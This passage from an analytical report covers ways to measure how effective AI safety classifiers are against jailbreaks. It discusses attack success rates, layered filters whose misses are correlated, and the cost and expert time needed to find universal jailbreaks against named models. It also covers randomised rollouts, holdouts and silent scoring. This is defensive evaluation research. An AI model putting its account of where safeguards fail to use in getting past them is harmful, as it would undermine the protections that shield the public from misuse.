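In the first five attempts, 43% of the prompts succeeded against Phi-3 Mini, but only 16% of the remaining ones succeeded in the next five. A simple explanation is that the easiest prompts succeeded first and left the harder ones behind, the same depletion that can distort a comparison of accounts. Topol suggests instead that the model's safety training may weaken in an early window, but this seems unlikely because every attempt started a new conversation with no access to the earlier ones.

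Topol also gives a median of two attempts to jailbreak Llama 3.2. Since 90% of the prompts never worked on that model, the median can only be based on the six that did.

The experiment has no safeguard beyond the models' own training and no users who learn from refusals. A provider could add a classifier to half of the runs and calculate its effectiveness after each attempt. The provider could then compare the decline caused by repetition alone with the decline in its logs. A larger decline in the logs might come from users learning.

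### Filters and layers

Controlled tests can also include the filters around a model. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, researchers ran ten published attacks on seven models and checked the prompts and replies with six filters. They used 417 harmful requests and 417 harmless ones on similar topics. Nearly every attack was detected by at least one filter, so the researchers conclude that earlier work may have overestimated how well jailbreaks work in practice.

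PromptGuard caught almost everything, but it also flagged every harmless request. On requests without a jailbreak, LlamaGuard caught 96% of the harmful ones and flagged 6% of the harmless ones. With GPT-4o as the target, between 3% and 48% of jailbreak attempts passed LlamaGuard's checks, depending on the attack, so its average effectiveness could change greatly if different attacks became popular.

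These pass rates count every attempt that got past the filter, whether or not it produced harmful help. In some cases, more attempts passed the filter than had succeeded without it. To calculate effectiveness, a tester has to count the attempts that both pass every check and produce harmful help. Most of these attacks were not designed to avoid filters, which gave the filters an advantage.

Providers usually combine several safeguards, and testing each one separately can make the combination look stronger than it is. If two safeguards check the same prompt, the chance that both miss it is

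p<sub>1</sub>p<sub>2</sub> + ρ√(p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>)p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>))

where p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> are the chances that each misses it and ρ is the correlation between their misses. If each misses 20% of prompts and the misses are unrelated, 4% get past both. With a correlation of 0.5, 12% do.

Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that tests of layered safeguards can answer three different questions, which researchers often confuse:

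- Can attackers get the same harmful requests past each safeguard if they write a separate prompt for each?
- Does the same prompt get past several safeguards?
- How often do attackers succeed against the whole system?

Replaying stored prompts answers the question about shared prompts, but a provider mostly needs to know how the whole system performs. The researchers would have expected 47% of attacks to get past all six safeguards, excluding the guard model, based on attacking each one separately. When they attacked the six together, 57% succeeded, compared with 65% against the best single safeguard. None of the four pairs they tested did better than its stronger member alone.

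Refusals of harmless requests added up in the same way. Based on the separate tests, all seven safeguards together were expected to refuse 60% of a set of harmless prompts, but they refused 83%. The tests used small, older models and single prompts, so the figures may not apply to current systems, but adding up separate tests is probably still a problem. Nested trials avoid it because they estimate what a classifier adds while all the other safeguards are running.

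### The cost of finding a jailbreak

Another way to measure a safeguard is by how much an attacker has to spend to defeat it. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak techniques, and another 500 chosen by an experienced tester, against four leading models in five areas, including chemical weapons and cyberattacks. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in at least one area.

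| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Average cost per jailbreak in the random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

An attacker needs only one jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost of finding and confirming the first one. Their estimates were $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the area. In biology, the random search found no jailbreaks for either model. FAR.AI explains in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that these figures assume the attacker has its tools and are not market prices.

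Timm and colleagues give a minimum cost of $14,200 where they found no working attack. This minimum depends on the size of the test as well as the strength of the safeguards. If none of 1,000 attacks works, the share of such attacks that would work is probably below 3 in 1,000, and the minimum is the cost of searching at that rate. If ten times as many attacks had been tried and all had failed, the minimum would have been about ten times higher with the same safeguards.

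Running the same attacks on successive models can show how their vulnerability changes over time. Grok 4.5 resisted all of the expert's combinations in biology, including ten that had worked on Grok 4.3. It was at least as vulnerable as Grok 4.3 in the other four areas. A single overall score would have hidden the improvement in biology.

### Expert time and average effectiveness

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) compares two models released six months apart. The first took about 10 minutes to break and the second over 7 hours, roughly 40 times as long. The 10 minutes do not include the time spent inventing the jailbreak, because the team used a public one it already knew. For another model, finding a jailbreak took about 5 hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds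 of harm. The team had broken every model it had tested.

More recent results are also measured in hours. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), AISI needed about six hours to get past the hacking safeguards of OpenAI's newest chatbot at the time. According to a summary of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card by Penligent, a security company, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours.

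FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of the difference from AISI's results may be that, before releasing the model, OpenAI fixed the specific attacks AISI had reported. FAR.AI also did not test attacks that adapt to the model's answers, and AISI expected further testing to uncover similar methods. An expert may therefore still be able to jailbreak a model in an afternoon even if it resists 1,500 fixed attacks.

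Expert time and effectiveness among users can move in opposite directions. Expert time depends on the easiest way past a safeguard that a skilled person can find, whereas effectiveness depends on the methods users try. Suppose that in March experts need one hour to break a classifier, and it prevents 80% of the user jailbreaks that would otherwise succeed. The provider fixes the weakness the experts found, and by September they need seven hours. Meanwhile, someone spends seven hours finding a new jailbreak and posts it, and so many users copy it that effectiveness falls to 40%.

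The reverse can happen if a provider blocks the jailbreaks that most people copy while experts develop a faster technique and keep it private. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated method for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Such a method could sharply reduce the effort experts need while ordinary users' success rates have yet to change.

Expert time may matter more for the most serious harms, because a single success could be catastrophic, while average effectiveness is probably the better guide for common misuse such as fraud. With either measure, testers and graders need the same definition of success. When a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5, Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the examples did not count because a true jailbreak has to provide meaningful help with high-risk activities.

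### Randomised rollouts and holdouts

Tests with experts or stored prompts can't measure how ordinary users react to a safeguard. To measure that without confounding, a provider can randomly choose which accounts to screen. In a randomised rollout, every account eventually gets the classifier, but in random order. In a holdout, a small random group stays unscreened after everyone else has the classifier.

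Rollouts and holdouts both remove confounding by suspicion. A rollout provides an unscreened comparison group only until it ends, whereas a holdout provides one in every attack wave. Neither solves the problems of shared jailbreaks, bans that remove persistent attackers, or unreliable graders. A small holdout also measures the classifier's effect on one account while nearly all others are screened, which may differ from the effect of switching it off for everyone.

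Suppose a provider with a million accounts leaves a random 1% unscreened for three months. If 0.5% of unscreened accounts and 0.1% of screened ones achieve a jailbreak, that is 50 of the 10,000 unscreened accounts and 990 of the rest. The classifier's effectiveness is then 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from 73% to 85%. Screening the 10,000 accounts too would have prevented about 40 jailbreaks.

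Attackers may look for the unscreened accounts and share them. The provider can make this harder by changing the holdout every two weeks, but it then learns little about the effect of longer exposure.

A provider can use even a short randomised period to check an emulation. It could randomise the order of the rollout for half of its accounts and screen the other half in order of suspicion. It would then run a nested trial on the second half, standardise the result to the same mix of accounts and compare the two estimates. If the randomised half gives 75% and the emulation gives 50%, the logs probably lack something that made the provider suspicious. If the two agree, the provider has more reason to trust emulations of other rollouts that used the same screening rules. But agreement in one attack wave does not guarantee agreement in the next, and a study that leaves out the riskiest accounts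 provides little evidence about them.

Withholding protection is unacceptable for the gravest harms. In a medical trial, the participants bear most of the risk and can consent to it. If an unscreened user gets help with a biological weapon, the victims are other people who have not consented. Medical researchers also justify randomisation by uncertainty about which treatment is better, whereas a provider that has built a classifier against weapons requests usually has good reason to think it blocks some of them.

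Because such harms are so rare, the provider would also learn very little about them from a holdout, while still accepting a small risk of catastrophe. If one unscreened account in a million succeeded, a holdout of 10,000 accounts would have a 1% chance of containing even one success.

### Tests that keep everyone protected

Providers can still randomise without taking away existing protection. When a new classifier can't reach every account at once, they can randomise the order in which accounts get it. If the riskiest accounts must come first, they can randomise within groups of similar risk. No account should wait longer than the rollout requires, because slowing it down for the study would amount to a holdout.

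Another option is to randomly assign accounts to different versions of a safeguard, such as the current classifier and its successor, or the usual threshold and a stricter one. This measures the difference between the versions but not how much either prevents, so the new version's advantage can stay the same while both become less effective. Suppose the new version allows half as many successes as the old one. If the old one is 60% effective, the new one is 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 80% effective. If new attacks reduce the old version's effectiveness to 20%, the new version's falls to 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 60%.

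Testers can take the place of unscreened users. OpenAI let AISI switch off selected safeguards while it looked for ways around the company's biological protections. Randomly switching a safeguard on or off for each tester would measure its effect on their success without exposing the public. The result would apply to experts following instructions, not to ordinary users.

In silent scoring, a classifier scores live conversations without blocking anything, while the existing safeguards stay active. Cunningham and colleagues used this method to measure how often their classifier flags ordinary traffic. To estimate protection as well, a provider would need to grade a random sample of conversations for harmful help. If the silent classifier flags 80 of 100 successful jailbreaks, it could have prevented up to 80% of them. If 30 of those 80 users would have found another way after being blocked,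 it would have prevented only 50%.

Silent scoring could also measure decay directly. The provider could keep a frozen copy of its March classifier and use it to score each later month's traffic while the updated version does the blocking. A falling detection rate among graded jailbreak attempts would mean that the attacks had become less like those the March version can detect. However, users would be adapting to the updated version, so the frozen copy's detection rate might fall more slowly than if it were doing the blocking.

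Published tests by AI companies include some requests from live traffic. OpenAI replayed difficult ones to GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol and reports that Astra handled them more safely. This compares the two models on the same realistic prompts. But prompts chosen for their difficulty don't represent everything users send, so the result can't be converted into average effectiveness.

A provider could go further and run a random sample of each day's blocked prompts with the classifier off, in a closed system where no user sees the reply. Graders would then count how many prompts produced harmful help. This would test current attacks without removing protection from any account. To learn what the blocked users did next, the provider would still need records that follow accounts over time.
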